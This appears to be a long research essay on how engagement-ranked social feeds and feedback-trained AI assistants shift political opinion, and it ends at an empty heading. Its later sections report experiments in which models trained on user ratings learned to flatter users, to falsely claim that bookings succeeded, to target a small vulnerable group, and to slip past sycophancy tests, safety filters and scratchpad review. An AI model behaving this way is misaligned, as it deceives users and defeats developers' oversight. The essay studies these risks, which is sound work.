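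Parfit changed his mind about why the torturers act wrongly in the difficult cases. One explanation is that each torturer imposes a large total of suffering, made up of a thousand tiny amounts. The other is that each belongs to a group who together cause great suffering. To choose between them, he imagined that only one torturer comes to work, on a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes, and presses the button once. Many people think this torturer does nothing wrong, so in 1984 Parfit preferred the second explanation.

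Parfit (1988) returned to the effects of single acts in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*. He argued that it can't matter whether the rest of the pain comes from other torturers or from a lightning flash that set the machines halfway. An assistant's tilt likewise adds to the influence of friends, newspapers and political parties. On Parfit's later view, a company would be responsible for what its assistant's tilt adds, whatever else influences opinion.

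In a talk on what he called the "triviality problem", Parfit compared giving one person an extra year of life with giving each of a million people an extra minute. The year seems better, but if a million people each face this choice and all give the minutes, everyone gains a million minutes, or nearly two years, instead of one year. A reader of *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012), a blog post, objected that a choice can be bad when repeated a million times without being wrong when made once. This objection is a reasonable defence of a single biased reply, but a weaker defence for a developer, who sets the bias of millions of replies by releasing one model.

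Philosophers still disagree about this. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepted Parfit's conclusion about imperceptible effects but found his three main arguments for it highly questionable. Spiekermann also describes a dispute over Shelly Kagan's proposal that some small contribution must always cross a threshold and trigger a noticeable harm, so every contribution risks causing that harm. Julia Nefsky replied that pain may have no such thresholds.

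Suppose a referendum result is equally likely to be anything from a ten-point defeat to a ten-point win. Moving 1.6% of voters from no to yes changes the margin by 3.2 points and turns a defeat into a win 16% of the time. So a change that none of the voters noticed could decide the outcome.

The torture cases show at most that the smallness of each effect doesn't excuse the total harm. They can't show that a shift in opinion is harmful, because pain is bad for whoever feels it, while a change of mind may be an improvement. Effects on opinion may also not add up if people forget a slight nudge or hear the other side the next day.

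In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) object mainly to the power that a few people gain over a great many. They use the term "stochastic manipulation" for targeted influence that is unlikely to change any one person but has a real effect on a group. They don't think it gravely wrongs the individuals. If an unlikely attempt that happened to succeed were as serious as a near-certain one, everyone on whom the attempt failed would also have a weighty complaint, and Benn and Lazar find that implausible.

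Benn and Lazar have in mind systems that companies build to shape behaviour. In drift, nobody is using the power to shape behaviour. But a company that has measured a tilt and can choose whether to correct it has some of that power, even if it didn't want it.

### Hard cases

Some aggregate shifts are good, such as when people overestimate what a wealth tax would raise and an assistant's answers bring their estimates closer to the evidence. Carroll and colleagues give the similar example of a news recommender that keeps people informed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. It still matters why an assistant's answers lean towards the truth. They should change with the evidence if developers reward accuracy, but may not if they lean that way only because users like what they hear.

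Random tilts are less worrying, but they don't always cancel. If an assistant pushed each person in the earlier survey up or down by 2 points at random, the average would stay at 50 and the spread would rise only from 10 to 10.2, compared with 12 when it confirmed everyone's opinion. A model that leaned left on taxes and right on policing could look balanced overall and still influence a vote on taxes. Anyone who claims that tilts cancel therefore has to specify whether they cancel across people, topics or time.

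A neutrality policy such as the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a deliberate attempt to govern how answers affect opinion. It could shift opinion across a population, for example by drawing people with strong views towards the middle. On a factual question where the evidence is one-sided, giving both sides equal space could make people less accurate. The policy is more deliberate than drift but less covert, because the company has published it and people can criticize it. An answer that follows the policy can still tilt towards one side, because it has to present one first. Randomizing the order would remove that tilt, though training could still favour one side through tone or length.

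Newspapers also shift opinion, sometimes on purpose, and many choose headlines by testing which ones people click. Influence is not wrong merely because it shifts a population's opinions, or most journalism would be wrong. But a newspaper's slant is easier to discover, because its readers often know its politics and a critic can quote the same front page that everyone else saw. Conversations with an assistant are private and worded differently each time, so a user who suspects a slant has only her own conversations as evidence.

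### Is it just influence?

These cases support the serious objection that influence that is neither covert nor intended is just ordinary influence. Teachers, friends and books change people's minds, and an assistant whose answers never did so would be useless. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* points out that not all influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues note that even a rule against all intentional influence would forbid a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn.

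A widely used assistant reaches many people, and any slant it has pushes them in the same direction. Suppose a thousand teachers each have a slant of two points in a random direction. Their slants mostly cancel out, so the average their students meet will typically be about 0.06 points. If all the students use one assistant with a two-point slant, the average is two points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the related concern that influence could become concentrated among the suppliers of persuasive AI even if everyone had equal access to it.

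Users haven't consented to this kind of influence, either. Someone who asks about the tax agrees to hear an answer, but she can't agree to a slant she doesn't know about. Even if she knew and didn't mind, she couldn't consent for the other people the vote will affect. For this reason, Benn and Lazar argue that individual consent does little to make such power legitimate.

School textbooks also reach millions of people with a shared slant that no pupil consents to. Societies tolerate this partly because anyone can read the books and object. The scale, shared direction and lack of consent in an assistant's influence are therefore better reasons to let outsiders inspect its overall slant than to prohibit the influence.

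Companies may also have a duty of care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the law could consider whether harm was foreseeable, as it does in negligence cases, instead of whether the AI system intended it. By that standard, a company might be at fault if it had good reason to expect a harmful bias in its assistant and could have checked for it cheaply, even if the company had not manipulated anyone.

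## What engagement-ranked feeds have done to opinions

Evidence from similar systems can help a company judge whether to expect user feedback to bias its assistant. Social media feeds have the longest record, because platforms have ranked posts by users' behaviour for at least a decade. Twitter (now X) introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016. By 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, such as reposting, replying or lingering on it for two minutes.

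### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this algorithm's choices with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each of their two feeds. They then answered questions about each tweet, in random order.

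Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (both by 0.24). People said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). They answered straight after reading each tweet, so the study doesn't show that the feelings lasted.

Twitter users liked the ranked feed as a whole only slightly better than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Yet in Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A company that chooses between feeds by time spent can therefore end up showing political content that its users say they would rather not see.

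Arguments may explain part of this gap. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15), which was stronger among Democrats (−0.23).

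Epstein and colleagues found, in data from only 149 people, that users mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well. When ranking posts, X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Someone who replies to posts because she disagrees with them may therefore see more posts she disagrees with. Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possibility that still needs a causal test.

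Milli and colleagues simulated an alternative to engagement ranking, based on what people say they want to see. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the 20 or so she had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards her opponents stayed about the same.

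The researchers avoided much of this problem by putting the less hostile tweet first when two had the same rating. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. A real platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil posts by opponents that people would welcome.

### Switching the algorithm off

A feed can favour hostile posts without changing anyone's opinions. The largest tests of whether feeds change people took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when Meta, which owns both, worked with academic researchers. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, randomly assigning some of them to a chronological feed for three months.

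The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that on Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content than the usual feed. People with the chronological feed also used the platforms less. They spent 37% more time per day than the average American user, compared with 73% more for people with the usual feed.

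Their political attitudes didn't change significantly, whether measured by issue polarization (how far apart the two parties' supporters are on policy) or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). Their political knowledge didn't change significantly either.

Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed all reshared posts for three months, which cut the share of political news in people's feeds by more than half. Participants knew less about the news afterwards but were no less polarized. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the other, which reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of roughly 23,000 users. After three months, this had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective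 polarization and ideological extremity.

Most Facebook users weren't cut off from opposing views. The median user got about half of her content from like-minded sources, 15% from the other side, and the rest from neither. *Consensus or conflict?* (2026), a review of research on recommenders and polarization, finds more evidence that recommenders narrow what people see than that they cut people off from other views.

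Some critics question how independent the Meta studies were. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes Michael Wagner, the project's appointed academic observer, as saying that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Wagner nevertheless considered the studies rigorous and carefully checked. The researchers suggest that three months may have been too short, and point out that participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm was ranking.

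### Switching it on

Another possible explanation is that the algorithm had already affected users' opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The study didn't need the company's help, because in 2023 X let every user choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. It randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before.

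| Result after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top policy priorities that were Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
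| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, by 4.7 percentage points on policy priorities and 5.5 on the Trump investigations. After seven weeks, their opinions looked much like those of people who had used the algorithm all along. An index combining all the policy and news questions rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and affective polarization didn't change.

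Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations. The reported p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a reversal as large as the original shift is very unlikely.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference largely to whom people follow. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative accounts, particularly political activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5), so going back to a chronological feed would not remove these posts. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to showing a feedback loop, because the algorithm changed whom people chose to follow, and a platform would later treat those choices as the user's own preferences.

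However, the results for switching on the engagement-ranked feed come from only about 1,200 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. These people had chosen the chronological feed, and may react differently from people who never changed the default. They were slightly older and better educated, for example. Adjusting for such differences didn't alter the results, but the groups could still differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

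### Changing what the algorithm promotes

These experiments mostly replaced one whole feed with another, which makes it hard to tell what caused any effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that instead changed how often people saw one kind of post. In the summer of 2024, the researchers gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four.

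The experiment lasted ten days. After three days of normal use, the extension began moving flagged posts down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others. The researchers compared each group with a control group whose feed stayed the same. People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8).

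Each result is only just distinguishable from zero, but opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so the experiment is an example of influence that most of the people affected didn't notice. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

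A longer experiment found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Some promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity, or that would appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties by 1.5 degrees.

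They had no significant effect on news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for political violence, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The polarization result would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing because Piccardi and colleagues found a change in the same direction.

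Slanted video recommendations had less effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). In three of them, participants started with a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. Some always got two recommendations from each side. For others, three of the four recommendations matched the side of the video they had just watched.

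Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Slanted recommendations had only two significant effects, both in the third experiment, where opinions shifted by 0.03 and 0.05 in the conservative direction. A fourth experiment, in which some people watched increasingly extreme videos, also found no substantial effect.

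But the slanted recommendations changed little of what people watched. They raised the share of chosen videos from people's own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter to half a video per person. Starting moderates on a liberal rather than a conservative video changed their opinions by two to three times the smallest shift the researchers could reliably detect. If opinions respond roughly in proportion to what people watch, the slanted recommendations would have had an effect close to the limit of detection. The experiments are good evidence against rapid mass radicalization, but not against a slow effect over years.

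### Why the results differ

Attitudes changed within ten days on X but not in three months on Facebook, so the length of the experiments doesn't explain the pattern. The amount of politics people saw may matter more. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with 13.5% of content on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram in the 2020 study. The studies classified posts differently, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

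The direction of the switch also matters. Meta's experiment took the algorithm away from people who had already used it, and doing the same on X also had no effect. The Facebook result therefore doesn't show that the algorithm never influenced anyone. Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some support for this explanation, because those people also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, from 2020, leaving reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

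Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so a chronological feed already contains some of the algorithm's influence. Comparing it with an engagement-ranked feed could therefore understate what the algorithm has done over several years.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. Replacing the whole feed left affective polarization unchanged on Facebook and X, while targeted changes to hostile or constructive posts reduced it. Opinions on current events may be easier to change than feelings about a party. A measure of polarization can also miss a shift in which everyone moves the same way, as in the earlier survey example.

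Finally, some effects may be too small for an experiment to find. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting a change of 0.03 standard deviations takes more than 17,000 people per group, or fewer if researchers adjust for people's earlier answers. Such a change could still matter in an election. By the earlier calculation for the wealth tax, it would move about 1% of people across the midpoint, and the shift of 0.12 on X would move nearly 5%.

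### Engagement, or one platform and its owner

The conservative shift on X doesn't show that optimizing for engagement generally makes people more conservative, because ranking by predicted engagement is only one difference between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithmic feed also adds posts from accounts people don't follow and applies any other rules the company has written.

Ranking by engagement could have caused the shift without anyone intending it. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 1.0 point more common. If conservative posts attracted more engagement on X at the time, an algorithm that ranked posts by engagement alone would have promoted them. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts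 with the most engagement across X in 2024 fit Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

X's owner, Elon Musk, is another possible cause of the algorithm's slant. The experiment took place more than six months after he bought the company, and Gauthier and colleagues caution that their results depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he took over. His ownership therefore can't fully explain the slant, though it may have strengthened it.

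The political effect of a ranking algorithm also differs between platforms. Compared with a chronological feed, the algorithm on X (formerly Twitter) showed people more political content, while Facebook's showed them less political content and much less from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's algorithm showed more uncivil posts and Twitter's similarly showed angrier ones, but this pattern may not hold on every platform, since Instagram's algorithm didn't increase uncivil content.

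Feeds also don't necessarily optimize only for engagement. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.20, but increased use of X by 0.32. If X's algorithm had been maximizing time spent, no alternative should have increased it. None of these experiments isolated the effect of engagement optimization, which would require a platform to vary only the weight it gives to engagement while keeping its other rules and the available posts the same.

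### Asking users what interests them

Some platforms have tried to correct for the weaknesses of engagement data by surveying users. In January 2026, Meta described a system that asks some viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Few viewings produce a rating, so Meta trained a model to predict the rest. The system modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and moves those with low ones down.

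In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, the share of high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and the share of low ones fell by 6.8%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.3%. Fewer than half of the previous method's positive predictions about people's interests were correct, compared with 63% of the new model's.

These results suggest that a platform can give people more of what they say they want without losing engagement. But Meta still judged the system partly by engagement and retention, and the survey measures only interest. Someone fascinated by a misleading video could honestly give it the highest score. Surveys about political posts might lead a platform to hide posts from the other side, as in the simulation by Milli and colleagues.

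### What carries over to assistants

The gap between what people respond to and what they say they want probably exists with assistants too. A thumbs-up resembles a survey answer, and a follow-up message is more like a reply on X. A developer who trained an assistant to prolong conversations could therefore reward answers that provoke people. The result about anger may not carry over, because much of the hostility in feeds is between political groups, and a private conversation has no opponents or audience. The GPT-4o episode showed that an assistant can please people by flattering them.

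Assistants that remember their users might have a lasting effect similar to the one on X. An assistant has no list of followed accounts, but it could store interests and opinions that its earlier answers helped form and use them in later answers. Going back to an older model might then leave some of the influence in place, much as switching off X's algorithm did. This is only a hypothesis, but it suggests researchers should study people who are starting to use an assistant as well as people who stop.

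A feed can promote only what somebody has already posted, but an assistant writes its own text, so training can slant its answers on any subject, even one that few people post about. Training also gives a developer more control than a platform has over its feed. A platform that wants less hostility has to find better posts or hide bad ones, while a developer can train an assistant to be civil in every answer.

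Feeds also influence the people who write posts. If angry posts get more attention, writers have a reason to post more of them. Experiments that change a few thousand feeds miss this effect, because writers still respond to everyone else's feeds. Assistants don't depend on writers in the same way, so an experiment that gave people different versions of an assistant would miss less, though it would still miss effects such as users repeating an assistant's claims to friends in the other group.

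The amount of exposure also differs greatly between feeds and assistants. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues saw an average of 158 posts a day, about a third of them political. Many people may ask an assistant about politics much less often, but people are likely to read an answer they asked for more carefully than a post they scroll past. The size of the effects in feeds is therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect from assistants.

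Assistants are easier to test than feeds in one way, because researchers can ask two versions the same question and compare the answers. But it is harder to find out what real users see. Milli and colleagues could collect two feeds for the same person at the same moment, but two conversations that start with the same question may soon diverge. A researcher's new account also lacks the memories an assistant has built up about a long-term user. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment because X let every user turn the algorithm off. An outside team could run the equivalent test on an assistant only if a developer also offered a version trained without user feedback.

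## What user feedback teaches a language model

Outside researchers can test whether feedback pushes a model's answers in a consistent direction by training smaller models on it, though they can't retrain ChatGPT with its users' ratings left out. Most of these experiments use simulated users, so evidence from real ratings is needed to show whether people reward answers for matching what they already believe or like to hear.

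### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In a typical round, the model held 160 short conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The ten conversations with the best ratings counted as thumbs-up and the ten with the worst as thumbs-down. Training made replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and those like the thumbs-down ones less likely, and the next round started from the updated model. The researchers chose a method that needs only good and bad labels because that is what a thumbs button provides.

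They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| People with a harmful habit ask for support | Approval of the habit | Encourage the habit |
| People book tickets or travel through a tool that always fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| People ask whether to try something risky | Good experiences after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more people try it |
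| Liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users ask about politics | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model did almost none of this, though it sometimes gave bad advice about risky activities and agreed with users about politics fairly often. The new behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

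Each political conversation consisted of one question and one answer. The model inferred the user's opinion from the question and scored well by matching it, so changing anyone's views would not have improved its score. The booking and risky-activity settings did reward influencing users, because those who gave up on the booking or tried the activity tended to rate later replies more highly. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiments are therefore better evidence that feedback can teach a model to please people than that it can teach a model to change them slowly.

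### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Most people with a harmful habit would probably not reward an assistant for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded encouragement. The model saw a short profile of each user, which implied that the person either was easily led or made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Users' opposing preferences partly cancel out only when everyone gets the same answer. A model that can tell users apart can give each group the answers it prefers, so even a small group can shape the answers it receives.

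The cue could be unrelated to the user's character. In one variant, half the users rewarded harmful behaviour and half didn't, and their profiles differed only in whether they liked red or blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster. In another variant, the opening message didn't distinguish the two groups, so the model had to judge from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% of conversations with users who didn't.

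The researchers tested small minorities only in the harmful-habit setting, so the 2% result does not show that a model would do the same with political views. The number of such users probably matters more for learning than their share, and 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would have been ten million people.

### Tests and filters that failed

Tests run before release may not catch a model like this. Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one test for toxic language. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and the second checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user says they like it. Scores often barely changed after training on user feedback. For the model that targeted 2% of users, they did not change at all, presumably because no test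 question resembled the profiles that triggered the behaviour.

Adding safety data to the training could make harm harder to detect. The researchers mixed in examples from standard safety datasets, up to 75% of the total. In the harmful-habit setting, this did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the model had become safer.

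The other safeguard used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, which often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a booking had worked. The model instead learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter mostly failed to recognize as a problem.

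In the harmful-habit and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned the behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. A filter that removed every openly partisan answer would still leave many mildly slanted ones. If users consistently preferred those, the model could learn the slant and might give answers more slanted than the ones it learned from.

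Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained model reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### How far the simulations reach

Experiments with simulated users can show that a training method can produce a behaviour, but not how often it would do so with real users. In the political setting, Williams and colleagues told the simulated users to reward agreement, so the experiment assumes that real people do. They acknowledge other unrealistic details, such as a booking tool that never works, but argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers.

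Llama-3-8B is also small by current standards, and a larger model could be better at resisting this pressure or exploiting it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports both effects among 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained in three of the four settings (all but the bookings). Half of the simulated users rewarded the harmful behaviour, and the researchers measured how much worse the model treated that half than the other.

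Larger models showed a smaller gap between the two groups with harmful habits (a rank correlation of −0.84 with model size), but a larger gap with risky activities and politics (0.81 and 0.72). In the political setting, the gap was how much more a model took the user's side when the user sounded entrenched than when they sounded open to other views. The model had to infer this from the user's writing, which larger models are presumably better at. In the harmful-habit setting, the profile stated which group the user was in, and the model was playing a life coach. Controlled tests suggested that such differences explained why the trend reversed.

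What a model learns from feedback also depends on the training method. Williams and colleagues kept the ten best conversations out of 160, so even a rare harmful reply could become a training example. Eshuijs and colleagues instead had the model write five replies to the same message and compared them. This method can usually reinforce only what the model already does fairly often, which gives some protection to a model that starts out safe. It gives less protection against a slight slant, because an ordinary model already puts each side of the wealth-tax argument first much of the time.

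### Two audiences, two models

User feedback can slant the answers that everyone receives only if the audience leans one way on balance. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when two copies of the same model learn from politically opposite audiences.

The researchers used American survey questions with known responses from Democrats and Republicans. For each of 500 questions that divided the parties, the model wrote eight candidate answers. Fifty synthetic users then each picked their own party's most popular answer over its least popular one. For one copy of the model, 90% of these users were Democrats and 10% Republicans, and for the other copy the shares were reversed. The researchers trained each copy directly on the resulting pairs, without a separate reward model.

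They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties also differed widely.

| Model | Questions answered differently, stronger training | Questions answered differently, weaker training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested |

The weaker training went through the data once instead of twice and changed the model a third as much at each step. The 3.1% is only five answers out of 160, so the amount of training made a large difference.

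Some of these disagreements could be random. Two copies trained on the same audience might also differ, and the researchers did not train such a pair. The direction of the differences is more convincing. The researchers ran the stronger training five times for each model, and in all 15 runs the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. For any one model, five out of five would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

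In some models, the slant could also spread to subjects that users had never rated, so ratings of answers about immigration could change answers about a wealth tax. When the researchers removed a subject area, such as economic policy, from the training questions, the two Qwen copies still gave different answers to about 40% of the questions in that area, and most of the partisan difference remained. Mistral's slant carried over reliably only to questions about the economy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's was inconsistent.

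Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90/10 split as a stress test. Their synthetic users also always side with their own party, which real Democrats and Republicans don't. On a question where the parties favour opposite answers, such an audience produces a 90–10 preference. Under the formula for reward models, that preference corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2, more than 25 times the 0.08 for a 52–48 split. The experiment shows the direction of the pressure, but the pressure from an ordinary audience would be much weaker.

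### Pooling the feedback

A developer with several models, or several companies acting together, could pool feedback so that every model learns from the same public. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on an even smaller version of Qwen by replacing part of each audience with users drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
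|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered differently | 31.9% | 21.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 3.8% |

In a related test without pooling, raising the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 20 to 50 increased the disagreement from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%, although the questions and the political mix stayed the same. Each figure comes from a single run. Both tests included a condition with 20 users per question and no pooling, and their results for it were 31.9% and 26.9%, so chance alone can evidently move a result by about five points. The differences between 10, 20 and 50 users are therefore uncertain, but chance variation of that size can't explain a fall from 31.9% to 3.8%.

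Pooling feedback keeps models from drifting apart, but they can still all drift in the same direction. If the whole population slightly prefers one way of presenting a tax, every model that learns from the pooled feedback will move towards it, and their slants won't cancel out. Törnberg and colleagues make the related point that somebody still has to decide whose preferences count in the pool.

### When people choose the model that learns from them

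Politically different audiences will form only if people choose assistants partly on political grounds. Some evidence suggests they do. In a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task, when researchers paid people for accurate answers. In 71% of cases, people went back to a model they had preferred before.

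To see what happens when choice and training affect each other, Törnberg and colleagues built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple actors follow fixed rules. It places 5,000 users and four AI models on a political scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, and the models start close to 0. In each round, every user picks one model. The probability that a user at position *x* picks a model at position *z* is proportional to

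$$e^{-\alpha |x - z|}$$

where α is how much users care about political fit. Each model then moves towards the average feedback of the users who picked it:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(\bar{f}_t - z_t) - \lambda z_t$$

Here *f̄* is that average, η is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ is a pull back to the centre, which stands for whatever a developer does to keep the model neutral.

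A simplified version with two models shows how the loop works. The models start at −0.05 and 0.05, and every user is at either −0.4 or 0.4. With α at 4, the researchers' main setting, a right-wing user picks the right-hand model 60% of the time, so that model's audience averages 0.079, further right than the model itself. With η at 0.05 and λ at 0.01, the model moves from 0.050 to 0.051, attracts a slightly more right-wing audience in the next round, and keeps moving right.

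With α at 2, the right-wing user picks the right-hand model only 55% of the time. The audience averages 0.040, and the model moves back towards the centre. In this simplified version, small differences grow only if α is above 3. A stronger pull to the centre, with λ at 0.05, raises that threshold to 5.

In the full simulation, with α set to 4, the models moved apart over 100 rounds and their audiences sorted themselves politically. A model that began slightly left of the others nearly always ended up to their left. The separation largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback between models or gave every model the same pooled feedback.

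It is unclear whether real markets are above the threshold. The choices in the companion experiment are compatible with values of α from about 1 to 4, depending on how much people thought the models differed. Only the upper part of that range would start the loop. With the weaker training from the earlier experiment, η is about 0.018 and the simplified threshold is about 3.9. Habit makes divergence easier because people who return to the same model keep giving it the same kind of feedback. But people may have picked Grok or Claude for their reputations, and nobody has tested whether users notice the kind of difference that feedback creates.

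The simulated users never change their minds. The loop depends only on which models they choose, so it could leave a country with politically divided assistants even if no assistant had ever persuaded anyone.

### One model with different answers for each group

A single assistant could also satisfy a divided public by telling each group what it likes. Törnberg and colleagues trained each of their three models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, this time stating the user's party in every example. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, and Qwen did so for 3–4%. GPT-OSS's results depended on how the researchers worded the prompt.

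When two copies of each model learned from separate audiences, Mistral's copies had diverged the least and Qwen's the most. With one run per model, this may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that the same pressure can produce either a general slant or tailoring. Pooling feedback would not prevent tailoring, because the feedback in this experiment was already balanced. An auditor who asked the model neutral questions without revealing a party might find no slant.

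### Do real people reward agreement?

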